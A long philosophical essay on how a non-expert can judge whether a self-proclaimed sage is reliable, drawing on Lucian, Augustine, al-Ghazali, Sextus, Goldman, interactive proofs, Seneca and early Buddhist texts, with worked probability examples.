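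Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is surprisingly hard to say where her reasoning fails. Suppose she had good reason to believe on the first day that the tank was full. She could see that the gauge read full, so she had good reason to believe that the gauge was right. The same holds for the other nine days, so she has good reason to think it was right all ten times. An unreliable gauge is unlikely to be right ten times in a row, so she has good reason to think hers is reliable. Philosophers have disputed each of these steps, but Barnett argues that rejecting any of them creates problems. He instead rejects the initial assumption that Roxanne had good reason to believe the first reading. On his view, one may trust a source only if one already has reason to think it reliable.

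This is very close to premise 3, and it shows what would go wrong if we gave that premise up. If the miller may believe the stranger's answers without evidence that the stranger is reliable, he can do what Roxanne did. Suppose he asks ten yes-or-no questions that he can't check, and that a pretender would get each one right half the time. If he believes all ten answers, he must also believe that the stranger got all ten right, which a pretender would manage about once in a thousand tries. His confidence that the stranger is always right then rises from 10% to about 99%, though he hasn't checked any of the answers. He should instead treat each answer as 55% likely to be right, because there is a 10% chance that the stranger is always right and a 90% chance that he is guessing. His confidence would then stay at 10% however many answers he heard.

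Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses Roxanne's case under the heading "no-lose" epistemology. The name fits because no reading could have counted against the gauge. Roxanne would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record, so the likelihood ratio of that record is 1, as it was for the claim to be wise.

### Which kind of circle the stranger offers

If the circle is tolerable for eyesight but not for the gauge, the difference, according to Michael Bergmann, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is doubt. Someone who has begun to doubt his colour vision can't restore his confidence by checking colours with it, because the doubt has already undermined the beliefs he would use. Such a circle is malignant, but a circle can be harmless if no doubt has arisen. This explains well enough why people who have never had cause to doubt their eyes may go on using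 them. The encyclopedia objects that Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge either. She just doesn't know whether it works, and that seems enough to spoil her procedure.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws the line elsewhere. Using a crystal ball to confirm itself is foolish, and calling a witness reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic, but judging a witness critically by a rich body of his testimony need not be vicious. That seems right about witnesses, because the more a witness says, the more chances his hearers have to catch an error or a lie. But then the hearers are checking his statements against each other, or against what they already know, rather than just believing him.

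The stranger fails by Bergmann's standard and by the stricter one that Roxanne's case suggests. The miller has specific reasons to doubt him, because pretenders are common and rival sages contradict one another. The miller can also do without the stranger, as he did until last week, whereas nobody can give up perception and carry on with his life. Alston at one time emphasized this point about perception when he defended the habits of belief that people can't easily abandon.

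A defender of the stranger might answer that wisdom is a special case. If only the wise can see what is wise, as Augustine thought, then any evidence about wisdom must ultimately come from a wise person, and the sage is a basic source in Alston's sense. Even if that is true, it only excuses the stranger from producing other evidence. It gives nobody a reason to believe him, and every pretender could use the same excuse.

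The circle is also harder to notice after a long apprenticeship, which can make a doubtful source feel as basic as eyesight. Hermotimus has spent twenty years among the Stoics and judges his teachers by standards they taught him, and by those standards they do well. So Lycinus makes him answer as the layman he was when he chose them.

### An imam known by the need for him

Hasan-i Sabbah, who seized the mountain fortress of Alamut in 1090 and led the Ismaili Shia of Iran, proposed a more ingenious way for a teacher to vouch for himself. His treatise survives in a summary by the twelfth-century historian of religions al-Shahrastani. Hasan begins with people who think they can know God by their own reason, without a teacher. When one of them tells someone else that his reasoning is mistaken, he is teaching that person, and so concedes that people need teachers. Hasan then argues that if any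 teacher would do, nobody could object to an opponent's teachers, so people need one they can trust completely.

Hasan has to explain how people can find the infallible teacher. He argues that reason can show them they need such a teacher but can't supply one. The Ismaili imam claims to be that teacher, and he doesn't rest his claim on arguments that fallible people would have to judge. People recognise him because he fits their need, and they learn from him how great that need was.

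Hasan's argument is much better than "I am wise". If an infallible teacher must exist, if he must make himself known, and if only one person claims the position, then that person is the teacher. But the argument needs all three assumptions. Needing a teacher doesn't show that there is one, so Hasan has to assume, as Augustine did, that God wouldn't leave people without what they need. The argument also fails if a second man claims to be the infallible teacher, likewise without proof, because the need for a teacher supports his claim equally well.

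The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, made this kind of reply in his autobiography, *Deliverance from Error*. He grants for the sake of argument that people need an infallible teacher and says that Muslims already have one, Muhammad. If the Ismailis object that Muhammad is dead, he answers that their own imam is hidden. If they say that the imam has trained and sent out missionaries, he answers that Muhammad did too. He adds that even if the imam raised a questioner's father from the dead to prove himself, the questioner would still need to know that this was not magic and that God doesn't use wonders to mislead people. The questioner could settle that only by reasoning, which the Ismailis have told him not to rely on.

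Al-Ghazali's most practical point concerns a traveller who doesn't know which way to face for prayer. If he goes to ask the imam, the time for prayer will be over before he arrives, so he has to use his own judgement. The miller, with an offer that expires on Sunday, is in much the same position. Al-Ghazali adds that when he asked the imam's followers what they had learned from the imam, they could tell him nothing of substance. This is a different sort of criticism, which judges the teacher by his pupils. It wouldn't refute Hasan's argument, but it may well have put off more people than the logical objections did.

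### A judge for every judge

Lucian's dialogue raises a problem with relying on somebody else to certify a stranger who can't certify himself. Hermotimus is delighted to hear that a teacher of demonstration could show him which philosophy is true. Lycinus objects that somebody would have to vouch for the teacher, and somebody else for that person, "for how can we possibly know ourselves how to select the best judge?" He makes a similar complaint about proofs, saying that most rely on facts as doubtful as what they are meant to prove, and that the rest start from something obvious and leap to something that isn't, as when someone infers from the existence of altars that there are gods.

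Sextus Empiricus gives the general form of this argument in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that later sceptics used to make people suspend judgement. One is based on people's disagreement about the matter, and another on the fact that things appear differently to different observers. The other three block every way of settling the disagreement. If each proof needs a further proof, there is no starting point. If the proof at some stage depends on what it is meant to establish, the reasoning is circular. If the speaker stops and assumes something, he is relying on a bare hypothesis.

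Premise 4 mentions the endless chain and the loop but leaves out stopping, which is what people actually do. The miller might say that the schoolmaster is a sensible man and stop there. Sextus has three objections to stopping. First, an opponent can assume the opposite with equal right, so the innkeeper's customers may start from the innkeeper, who says that the stranger is a fraud. Second, someone who assumes a truth he should have proved makes people suspicious of it, and if what he assumes is false, everything he builds on it is unsound. Third, if assuming things is allowed, he might as well assume what he wanted to prove. The miller could then assume that the stranger is wise without asking the schoolmaster.

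These are good objections to stopping at an arbitrary place, but if they ruled out every stopping place, they would also rule out believing that there is a tree in front of us. Sextus more or less accepts this. He grants that honey appears sweet and lives by how things appear, but he suspends judgement about whether it really is sweet. If, as Alston thinks, people may believe what they plainly see, the chain of vouchers can end at something the miller has observed for himself, but not at a voucher's wisdom, which he hasn't observed and, if premise 5 is true, cannot observe.

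Long chains are poor evidence even when they do end. Suppose the town doctor has talked with the stranger and says the stranger is a real expert. The doctor says this of seven real experts in ten, but also of three pretenders in ten, so his word has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 and raises the miller's probability from 10% to about 21%. Suppose instead that the miller hears of this only from the schoolmaster, who gets the doctor's verdict backwards three times in ten. The schoolmaster will then call a real expert real 58% of the time and a pretender real 42% of the time, so his report raises the 10% only to about 13%. One more equally careless messenger brings it down to 11%, so two retellings remove most of the doctor's evidence.

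### Counting followers

When Hermotimus became a Stoic, he relied on a crowd rather than a chain of judges. Lycinus asks whether he counted the crowd, as in a show of hands, and he admits that he only estimated its size. He had also heard everybody say that the Epicureans loved pleasure, the Aristotelians money and arguing, and the Platonists glory, while the Stoics were manly and understood everything. Lycinus gets him to admit that these were the opinions of laymen, and pretends not to believe that an intelligent man of forty would choose a philosophy that way.

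Later Hermotimus complains that Lycinus won't accept even a multitude of favourable witnesses. Lycinus reasonably replies that one witness who knew all the schools would satisfy him, but that no number of witnesses who each know at most one will persuade him. A contented Stoic who has never studied anything else can report that he is contented, but he can't know whether he would have been happier as an Epicurean, and neither can a thousand others like him. By this standard, one person who had spent ten years in each of two schools would be a better witness than all of them, at least on the choice between those two.

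Goldman's objection to counting heads is different, and it applies even to followers who do know the subject. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. On any question they are exactly as reliable as he is, since they give the same answers. Some models of how to combine opinions would therefore give each disciple some weight, so that the guru's opinion grew stronger with every recruit. Goldman shows with Bayes's theorem that it shouldn't. Let H be the claim in question, X the guru and Y a disciple. The likelihood ratio of both of them believing H is

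[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the guru's opinion alone supports H, and the second measures how much support the disciple's agreement adds. A perfect disciple believes H whenever the guru does, whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and his agreement adds no support.

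The second bracket is still 1 if the disciple follows the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is equally likely to accept the guru's true claims and his false ones. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Rumours spread through people like this, so hearing one from a fourth neighbour shouldn't make anyone surer of it than they were after the first.

### Three vouchers

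This makes a large difference. Suppose the doctor and two other people in town vouch for the stranger, and each is 7/3 times as likely to vouch for a real expert as for someone who isn't one. If each reached his opinion independently, the miller can multiply his odds by 7/3 three times, which raises his 10% to about 59%. If the other two merely repeat what the doctor told them, the miller hears the same three sentences but can multiply only once, which raises it to about 21%.

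Real cases mostly fall between these two. Suppose each of the other two copies the doctor half the time and makes up his own mind the other half. When the doctor has vouched for the stranger, each of them will vouch for him 85% of the time if he is real and 65% of the time if he is not. Each extra voucher then multiplies the odds that the stranger is real by about 1.3, which brings the miller's probability to about 31%. Even a moderate habit of copying removes most of the evidence the extra vouchers could have added.

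Goldman says a disciple's agreement adds evidence only if the disciple is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when he is wrong. He describes two ways this can happen. One person may reach a belief without relying on the other, like a second eyewitness or a second experiment. Or he may start from the other's reasons, look for objections the other never considered, and agree only after answering them. Two people can therefore be independent in this sense even if they have spoken to each other. If a schoolmaster hears the doctor's opinion, spends an evening trying to prove him wrong, and ends up agreeing, his agreement is further evidence that the doctor is right.

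People who vouch for an expert can fail to be independent even when none of them has copied another. If the doctor, the schoolmaster and the priest each meet the stranger alone, and he wins over all three with his beard and calm voice, a pretender with the same beard and voice would have won them over too. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence unless he has evidence against it. Goldman disagrees because people in the same field have very often learned from the same teachers, and novices can know this. Pollock's assumption seems even more clearly too generous for towns.

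David Coady objects that Goldman is unfair to followers. Someone who now repeats everything his teacher says may have used good judgement in choosing that teacher. His agreement then gives an outsider some evidence, even if he no longer thinks for himself about any particular question. This is a fair point, and it fits into Goldman's own formula. If followers tend to pick good teachers, a teacher with followers is more likely to be a good one, and so more likely to be right when they agree with him. The second bracket is then greater than 1.

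How far that helps depends on how the followers chose whom to follow. Each follower's choice counts as at most one endorsement, and his later agreement adds nothing. If he joined because the crowd was already large, as Hermotimus did, even his original choice counts for little. According to premise 5, a novice also can't choose well, so Coady's reply helps the stranger only if his followers had some way of telling that he was wise. The reply works better for doctors, whose patients at least know whether they got well.

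### Credentials and agreement among experts

Modern novices can usually look for a degree, a licence or a professional consensus. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners certify a student when he has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows the propositions they consider basic facts. A diploma therefore shows that he agrees with his examiners about these things. That is excellent evidence that he knows the subject if the examiners know it themselves, but otherwise it is evidence that he shares their mistakes. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials.

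American courts have had to work out how much to rely on such agreement. From 1923 to 1993, under the rule in *Frye v. United States*, they could admit a scientific method only if it was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court replaced this rule with four considerations, none of them necessary or sufficient, which still include general acceptance and add peer review. Judges are novices in most of the sciences that come before them, and both tests mostly let them ask other experts. The *Frye* rule had an obvious weakness. Astrologers generally accept the methods of astrology, so somebody has to decide which fields count.

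Experts don't face this problem to the same degree, because they can check colleagues against their own knowledge. Philip Kitcher, whose account Goldman uses, adds that a scientist then relies on the colleagues who pass this check to assess people whose work she can't judge herself. This chain of trust is short and starts from her own knowledge. A novice can start one only in a subject he already knows. The miller can check the schoolmaster's opinion of millwrights, but he learns very little from this about how far to trust the schoolmaster's opinion of sages.

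In a 2011 paper on democracy and lay assessments of scientific testimony, Elizabeth Anderson argues that ordinary people can judge scientists quite well by public signs. She ranks sources by expertise, from laypeople to scientists in other fields, active researchers in the field and its recognised leaders. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, fabricated data and habitual misrepresentation of opponents. She also considers whether someone avoids peer review or keeps repeating a claim without answering public refutations of it. Finally, she says the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Her main example is climate change, and she thinks someone with a secondary education and web access can apply all these tests.

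She seems to be right about climate change. The conflict-of-interest test also has some evidence behind it. Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about oncology can still find out who paid for a study, and should give a favourable one less weight if a drug company did. He can't easily discover a bias that a whole field shares, because the experts he might ask about it share it too.

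Scientific institutions produce most of Anderson's signs, such as doctorates, publications and citations. A novice who relies on them assumes that people in the field rise by being right. If biologists and creationists each had journals, degrees and recognised leaders, the signs within each group would look much the same. Goldman says he wouldn't believe the creationists even if they outnumbered the evolutionary scientists, because creationists depend more heavily on a few opinion leaders. A novice can sometimes judge how the two groups form their beliefs, but not by counting their members. When experts divide fairly evenly, he may have no good reason to go with the majority.

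The stranger's three answers do very differently on these tests. Astronomers have credentials, they agree about eclipses, and people who know no astronomy have seen eclipses happen when predicted. Historians and diplomats have degrees too, but their agreement about treaties is weaker evidence, because nobody has seen the outcomes of many fifty-year forecasts. Stoics, Epicureans and priests all teach how to live, but each group's examiners certify their own pupils, so a diploma in Stoicism would show only that the stranger is a good Stoic.

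Vouching can still add a great deal, since three independent vouchers raised the miller's confidence from 10% to 59%. But that calculation assumed that each voucher favours real experts at 7 to 3, and no voucher could supply that figure. Somebody could establish it for mechanics by seeing which of those the doctor recommended could repair a car, but to establish it for sages, they would first have to know which of the people he recommended were wise. If nobody can know that, the true ratio may be 7 to 3 or 1 to 1, and a fourth voucher would not help the miller find out which.

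## Testing an ability one does not have

If the miller can test the stranger himself, he doesn't have to rely on others to vouch for him. According to premise 5 of the circularity argument, he can't do this unless he already has the knowledge he came for.

### Only a doctor can test a doctor

An early argument for this comes from Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1927). Critias suggests that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what people know and don't know. Socrates sees that this would be useful, because people who had it would do only what they knew how to do, leave everything else to those who knew, and so live without error. He then asks how such a person would tell a real doctor from a pretender.

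Talking to the man about knowledge wouldn't help, because a doctor knows about health and disease. The tester would have to observe him dealing with these, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Socrates says nobody can judge this without knowing medicine, so the tester would have to be a doctor himself. In general, a craftsman can recognise only others of his own craft. Critias agrees, although he passed Socrates off as a doctor at the start of the dialogue.

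Lucian asks for less. Lycinus demands that Hermotimus have a trained judgement, like an assayer's sense for forged coin, and that he judge like the Areopagites, an Athenian court that sat in the dark so that its members would attend to the pleadings and not to the people pleading. Even someone who had settled on Stoicism would need this judgement, because only some professed Stoics know their own doctrines. Without it, Lycinus says, he would be led like a donkey by a dangled bunch of carrots. But an assayer doesn't need to be able to make gold or to own any. If judging wisdom is like assaying, the novice needs a skill that he lacks, but it isn't the sage's skill, so premise 5 is too strong.

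In the *Politics*, Aristotle states and answers much the same argument as Plato when he considers whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account. The objection is that only a physician can judge whether a physician has healed a patient, and only people who know geometry can choose a geometer. Aristotle replies that we let educated people who have studied medicine judge physicians, as well as those who practise it. He adds that the maker of a thing isn't always its best judge. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

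This is right about anything the user can experience for himself. A guest knows that the mushrooms tasted good, but the cook is more likely to know whether they will make the guest ill by morning. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) gives the example of a driver whose new brake pads work well. The driver has evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

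### Finding an answer and checking one

Judging a house is easier than building one, and the gap is just as clear in some arithmetic problems. Suppose someone asks the miller for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If he tries the prime numbers in order, he will do twenty-two divisions that fail before he reaches 83. If the stranger tells him that the answer is 83 and 97, he can check it with one multiplication and accept it without trusting the stranger.

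The multiplication shows that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, but not that the stranger is good at finding factors. If he proposed the number, he may have started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them, so the miller should choose the number. Some answers are also harder to check than others. The stranger would be right to say that 8,053 has no such factors, but the obvious way to check is to divide it by each of the twenty-four primes up to 89, which is as much work as answering the question from scratch.

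### The colour-blind tester

A defender of premise 5 could reply that the miller already knows how to multiply and only lacks patience. But people can also test an ability they lack completely. Suppose a man can't tell red from green. A friend gives him two balls that look identical to him and says one is red and the other green. He shows her a ball in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, and tosses a coin where she can't see it to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

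If she can see the difference, she will be right every time, and if she can't, she has to guess and will be right about half the time. A guesser's chance of getting all twenty rounds right is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the likelihood ratio of a perfect score is about a million. Even if the man first thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that she could tell the balls apart, after a perfect score he should think it slightly more likely than not.

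The test works because the man knows whether he swapped the balls, and his friend can find out only by looking. He can therefore establish that she has an ability he lacks, even though he will never see what she sees. This poses a problem for Augustine's claim that wisdom, unlike gold, is visible only to the mind that has it, since what the friend sees is also in her own mind.

He has established only that she can tell these two balls apart. If one of them has a scratch, she could pass without seeing any colour, so he should feel them carefully or repeat the test with new ones. He hasn't found out which ball is red, because she never had to say. And if she tells him that the red berries in his hedge are safe to eat, her twenty correct answers about the balls are no evidence that she is right.

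The tester would also have trouble passing his evidence on to others. An observer who watched all twenty rounds would have to consider that the two friends might have agreed on the swaps beforehand. To be as sure as the tester, the observer would have to do the test himself.

### Interactive and formal proofs

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study tests of this kind under the name *interactive proofs*. A *prover*, who may have unlimited powers of calculation, tries to convince a *verifier*, who has modest ones but can toss coins and ask questions. The procedure must meet two conditions:

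- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier always, or nearly always.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability, however clever or dishonest he is.

If a cheat passes one round with probability at most s, he passes k rounds with probability at most s^k, provided the verifier tosses a fresh coin each time. The verifier can therefore make the risk of being fooled as small as he likes by running more rounds.

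Most signs of wisdom lack soundness because a pretender can acquire them, for example by growing a beard or learning to speak calmly. He can't learn to guess correctly how a hidden coin landed. We also know how often a guesser will pass the coin test, whereas the miller could only guess how often the doctor recommends pretenders.

An interactive proof can also establish a claim that the verifier couldn't have settled himself. Suppose two maps show towns as unnamed dots, with lines for the roads between them. The stranger claims that the maps are of different countries, meaning that you couldn't turn one into the other by moving the dots around with their roads attached. With hundreds of towns, the miller can't try every arrangement. He tosses a coin to choose one map, secretly redraws it with the dots in random places, and asks the stranger which map he copied. If the maps really differ,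 a skilled enough person can always tell. If they are the same map drawn twice, the copy could equally have come from either, and the stranger will be wrong about half the time. Twenty correct answers in a row give the miller excellent reason to believe that the maps differ, and also that the stranger is skilled.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that, roughly, a verifier with little time can use this method to check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. These include claims about who can force a win in many board games. The result later influenced proposals for AI systems to debate each other before a human judge.

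A verifier can check a *formal proof* without asking any questions. Every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A, then B". A simple program can check each line by comparing symbols, and nobody has to understand what the lines are about. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then wrote the proof out formally and finished checking it by computer in 2014.

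Nguyen says that he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, and he suggests number theory as a subject where novices have no test. That is no longer quite right for formal proofs, which he could check by running a program, whether a person or a machine wrote them. He would have to trust the program, but it can be fairly short, and other people can write rival ones. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, but the person who submitted the proof may have copied it without understanding it. Somebody also has to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it means what people think it means.

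### Why this rarely works for advice on how to live

These examples refute premise 5 as a general claim, but they all depend on two things that may be missing when someone claims to be wise. There has to be a precise question, and the novice needs a check that he can carry out himself and that a pretender would probably fail. (Predictions that come true are a slower check of this kind.)

The miller could try to copy the ball test. He writes descriptions of two lives, a rich merchant's and a poor monk's, shuffles them, and asks the stranger which life is better. He repeats this twenty times, and the stranger picks the monk's every time. This shows only that the stranger can tell the descriptions apart and doesn't change his mind, which the miller could do himself. The stranger has to be right about which life is better, not just notice a difference as the colour-blind man's friend did, and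 the miller can't check his answer with a coin toss.

Nguyen discusses two philosophers who think the problem is general. Sarah McGrath says that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose moral judgment is sound. Michael Cholbi argues that asking a moral expert for reasons doesn't help people who can't recognise good advice, because they would also have to tell good moral reasons from bad ones.

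Non-experts can check some subjects indirectly, through another subject that depends on them. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen can find no field outside morality that depends on moral results in this way, so he thinks morality is plausibly a "cognitive island", a subject in which only experts can recognise experts.

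The miller may still be able to check parts of the stranger's advice. If the stranger says that the mill has lost money in seven of the last ten years, the miller can look in his ledgers. But he can't learn from them whether a person should want less. Later in the *Charmides*, Plato has Socrates say that all the other sciences together wouldn't make people happy without the science of good and evil. The miller would most like to test the stranger on that science, but he can't do so with the ledgers, the balls or the proof checker.

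Socrates spent much of his life testing people who claimed knowledge that he denied having. Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, argues that Plato's dialogues contain a procedure for recognising experts and that Socrates was an expert in using it. If so, the argument in the *Charmides* isn't conclusive. But Henry also thinks that this expertise supports Socrates' argument that nobody can be an expert in ethics, in which case there would be no such expert for the miller to find.

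### Judging a debate one cannot follow

Most experts offer ordinary arguments, which no program can check. Goldman distinguishes two ways such arguments can give a novice good reason to believe a conclusion. In *direct* justification, the novice sees for himself that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. This is rare, because many of the premises are esoteric. In *indirect* justification, the novice judges how much the speaker knows from the way the speaker argues.

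Suppose the two strangers debate the treaty in front of the town. The first answers every reason the second gives for thinking that it will collapse, but the second never answers the first's reasons for thinking that it will hold. The miller can't tell whether the answers are correct, but he can see who answered whom. Goldman calls the first stranger's advantage *dialectical superiority* and thinks it is some evidence of greater expertise. The best explanation of his performance may be that he knows more about treaties, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman adds that quick and smooth answers may also be a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one.

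Even to keep score, the miller has to recognise whether a reply bears on the point, which may take some knowledge of treaties. People who know very little can also be fluent. Goldman accepts that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns against relying on demeanour where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and is now in adversarial courts. *Plato on democracy and expertise* mentions the orator Gorgias, who claims in Plato's *Gorgias* that an orator will be more persuasive than a doctor, but adds that the orator shouldn't use this power to take away the doctor's reputation.

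How strongly a good performance in a debate indicates expertise depends on how well pretenders perform. Suppose that real experts answer every point in six debates out of ten, because many of them are poor speakers. If pretenders do so in two out of ten, the likelihood ratio is 3. If pretenders have practised and do so in nine out of ten, the ratio is about 0.67, and the miller should trust a man less for answering every point. Practice helps a cheat in a debate, unlike in the ball test.

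Debates are more useful when they lead to something the audience can check. Suppose the second stranger says that the treaty's third article lets either side withdraw after a year, and the first denies it. The miller, or anyone else who can read, can check the article at the town hall, even if it took an expert to see that it mattered.

A listener can sometimes follow arguments once somebody else has produced them. In one of Nguyen's cases, an academic has an adviser who keeps challenging his considered judgements with new arguments. The academic thinks them over, usually finds them better than his own, and changes his mind. Since the adviser keeps producing better arguments, the academic has reason to think the adviser is more expert than he is. Here too, checking is easier than finding. The test requires some competence in the listener, but Nguyen points out that hardly anyone thinks of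 himself as a complete novice in morality. A listener with poor judgement may still be impressed by poor arguments.

It is unclear how well real novices choose experts. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo say that nobody has given a systematic empirical account of how novices do it, so they turn to Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages in general. Mercier found that strong arguments make people more willing to accept even challenging conclusions, that people too tired to be vigilant become stubborn rather than gullible, and that people more readily accept what fits their existing views. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that significant groups still follow anti-science gurus.

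### Whether using the evidence takes expertise

Levy thinks the problem with debates affects every criterion on Goldman's list. He agrees that the criteria are appropriate and that people use them. But he argues that novices can't use them well enough to settle a lasting dispute, because that would take expertise. In a debate on climate change, he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

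Agreement among scientists seems more promising, but dissenters can say the scientists are just following each other. All scientists rely on their colleagues to some extent. The healthy amount varies by field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field can judge it. Credentials don't settle the matter either, because some dissenters have very good ones. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the organised campaigns to spread doubt about science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

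Levy compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who judges a subject outside his own. An expert on viruses who judges lockdowns is usually trespassing, which is a reason to distrust his verdict. A novice who decides which of two groups of climatologists is biased, or too deferential, is also judging a field he doesn't know. Levy infers that the novice's verdict is at least as unreliable as the trespasser's.

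On this view, people who trust the right scientists haven't usually applied the criteria any better than people who trust the wrong ones. Both groups look at credentials and accept those from institutions they already trust. The criteria help people extend their trust from old sources to new ones, but only people who already trust well will end up trusting the right experts. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice. He would rather change people's surroundings so that genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped buyers and sellers who no longer knew each other.

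If Levy is right, something close to premise 5 is true of lasting disputes. But he grants in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than answering the question from scratch, since the novice can build on whatever the rivals agree about. The novice may therefore need some knowledge of the field, but not the very knowledge he is asking for. Levy also says that when the evidence is easy to interpret, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. That makes lasting disputes a poor sample of the occasions on which people choose experts. For example, there is no public controversy about which of two axe-throwers can hit a target, because anyone can watch them throw.

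Levy also seems to underestimate how trust can begin. Nguyen trusts the licences of aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash, and he didn't have to know any engineering or trust an engineer to notice that. He presumably relies on newspapers to report the crashes he doesn't see, so Levy has a point even here. But once a novice has such a reason to trust a whole profession, he can extend that trust to its examiners and journals.

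Levy's objection is much stronger when the question is how to live. People have disputed this since long before Zeno, and no result comparable to the safety of planes shows which school is competent. When the miller hears a Stoic and an Epicurean argue, he has to judge their arguments with whatever sense of a good life he already has. That sense may be enough to catch an obviously bad argument, but he has no independent way to find out how far he can rely on it.

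## Character as evidence of good judgement

The miller can't check what the stranger says, but he can watch how the stranger lives. Augustine's wise man lives by what he knows, and even a fool can see how somebody lives, for example whether he pays his debts. So if good conduct is evidence of good judgement, premise 5 of the circularity argument is false.

The inference has three steps:

1. The stranger acts honestly, steadily and without greed whenever the miller sees him, so he has those traits.
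2. Someone with those traits says what he believes and doesn't claim to know what he doesn't.
3. What such a person believes about the matter is probably true.

The first step fails if the stranger is acting, the second if he is honest but overconfident, and the third if he is mistaken. If each step holds eight times in ten when the steps before it hold, all three hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

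### Seneca on the idea of a good man

Lycinus objected that Phidias couldn't have known a lion by its claw if he had never seen a lion. Hardly anyone has seen a sage, so it isn't obvious how the miller could know what a sage's conduct looks like. The Roman Stoic Seneca explains how people might form an idea of it in *More about Virtue*, his 120th letter to Lucilius. Nature gives them only the seeds, he says, and they get the rest by analogy. They know the body can be healthy and infer that the mind can be too. They see a brave or kind deed, admire it as if it were perfect, and overlook the faults beneath it. One of his examples is Fabricius, who refused King Pyrrhus's gold and warned him that the king's own doctor had offered to poison him. From such deeds people build up the idea of a goodness greater than any they have met.

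This is a decent reply to Lycinus, because someone who had seen only house cats could work out roughly what a much bigger cat's claw would be like. But Seneca also says that people naturally exaggerate whatever deserves praise, so the habit that gives the miller his idea of perfect virtue may also lead him to think he has found it after seeing one good deed.

Seneca warns that a spendthrift can look generous and a reckless man brave. Some people do one noble thing and never another, and some are brave in war but cowardly in civil life. So observers had to look for a man who was consistent in everything he did and whom training had made unable to act wrongly. Seneca treats consistency as the proof of greatness because false things don't last. He says only the wise man can be one person, while everyone else keeps changing masks.

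Consistency is good evidence that someone has a settled character, but much weaker evidence that the character is good. A miser can be the same in everything he does for sixty years. Seneca half concedes this when he tells Lucilius to live so that people can praise him, or at least identify him. Anyone judging character also has to know which differences in conduct count as inconsistency. A man who gives to one beggar and refuses the next may be fickle, or he may know something about the second beggar.

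### How to watch a teacher

The *Vīmaṃsaka Sutta* (*The Inquirer*, *Majjhima Nikāya 47*), an early Buddhist text, gives more practical instructions. In it, the Buddha tells monks who can't read minds how to find out whether he is fully enlightened. They should use their eyes and ears to check his conduct, looking first for impure conduct, then mixed, then pure. Next they ask whether he has been in this good state for a long time and whether fame has spoiled him. Finally, they ask whether he restrains himself because he has no desire for pleasure or because he is afraid.

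The question about fame is useful because good conduct in obscurity is poor evidence of how someone will behave with a following. The Buddha says that the dangers of fame don't appear in a monk until he is famous. The miller's stranger arrived only recently and has no following yet, so his good conduct so far is poor evidence of how he would behave with one.

In *The Scope of Free Inquiry*, Anālayo (2010) compares this text with a parallel version that survives in a fourth-century Chinese translation. In that version, the monks ask whether the teacher has practised for a long time or only temporarily, which Anālayo takes to be a question about consistency. He thinks the time since a teacher's enlightenment would be a poor test anyway. In another discourse, King Pasenadi doubts the Buddha for being young, and the Buddha warns him not to underestimate even a young monk.

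Whether the teacher is restrained by fear is the hardest thing to check, because a frightened man and a man without desires may behave alike. The monk in the Pali text offers two pieces of evidence. The first is that the teacher despises nobody, even people who behave badly, whereas someone who restrained himself only with effort would presumably resent those who didn't. The second is that the monk has heard the teacher say he is restrained without fear. By now the monk has watched the teacher for some time and has independent evidence that he is honest, so accepting his word differs from the self-certification that premise 3 rules out. But the teacher could still be wrong about his own motives, as honest people often are.

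In Thanissaro Bhikkhu's translation of the *Canki Sutta* on Access to Insight, the Buddha connects character with judgement more directly. A householder watches a monk for greed, aversion and delusion, and asks whether any of these could make the monk say "I know" when he doesn't, or urge someone to do what would harm them in the long run. This gives a reason for the second step of the inference. A greedy adviser claims knowledge because people pay for it, and a hostile one may give harmful advice on purpose.

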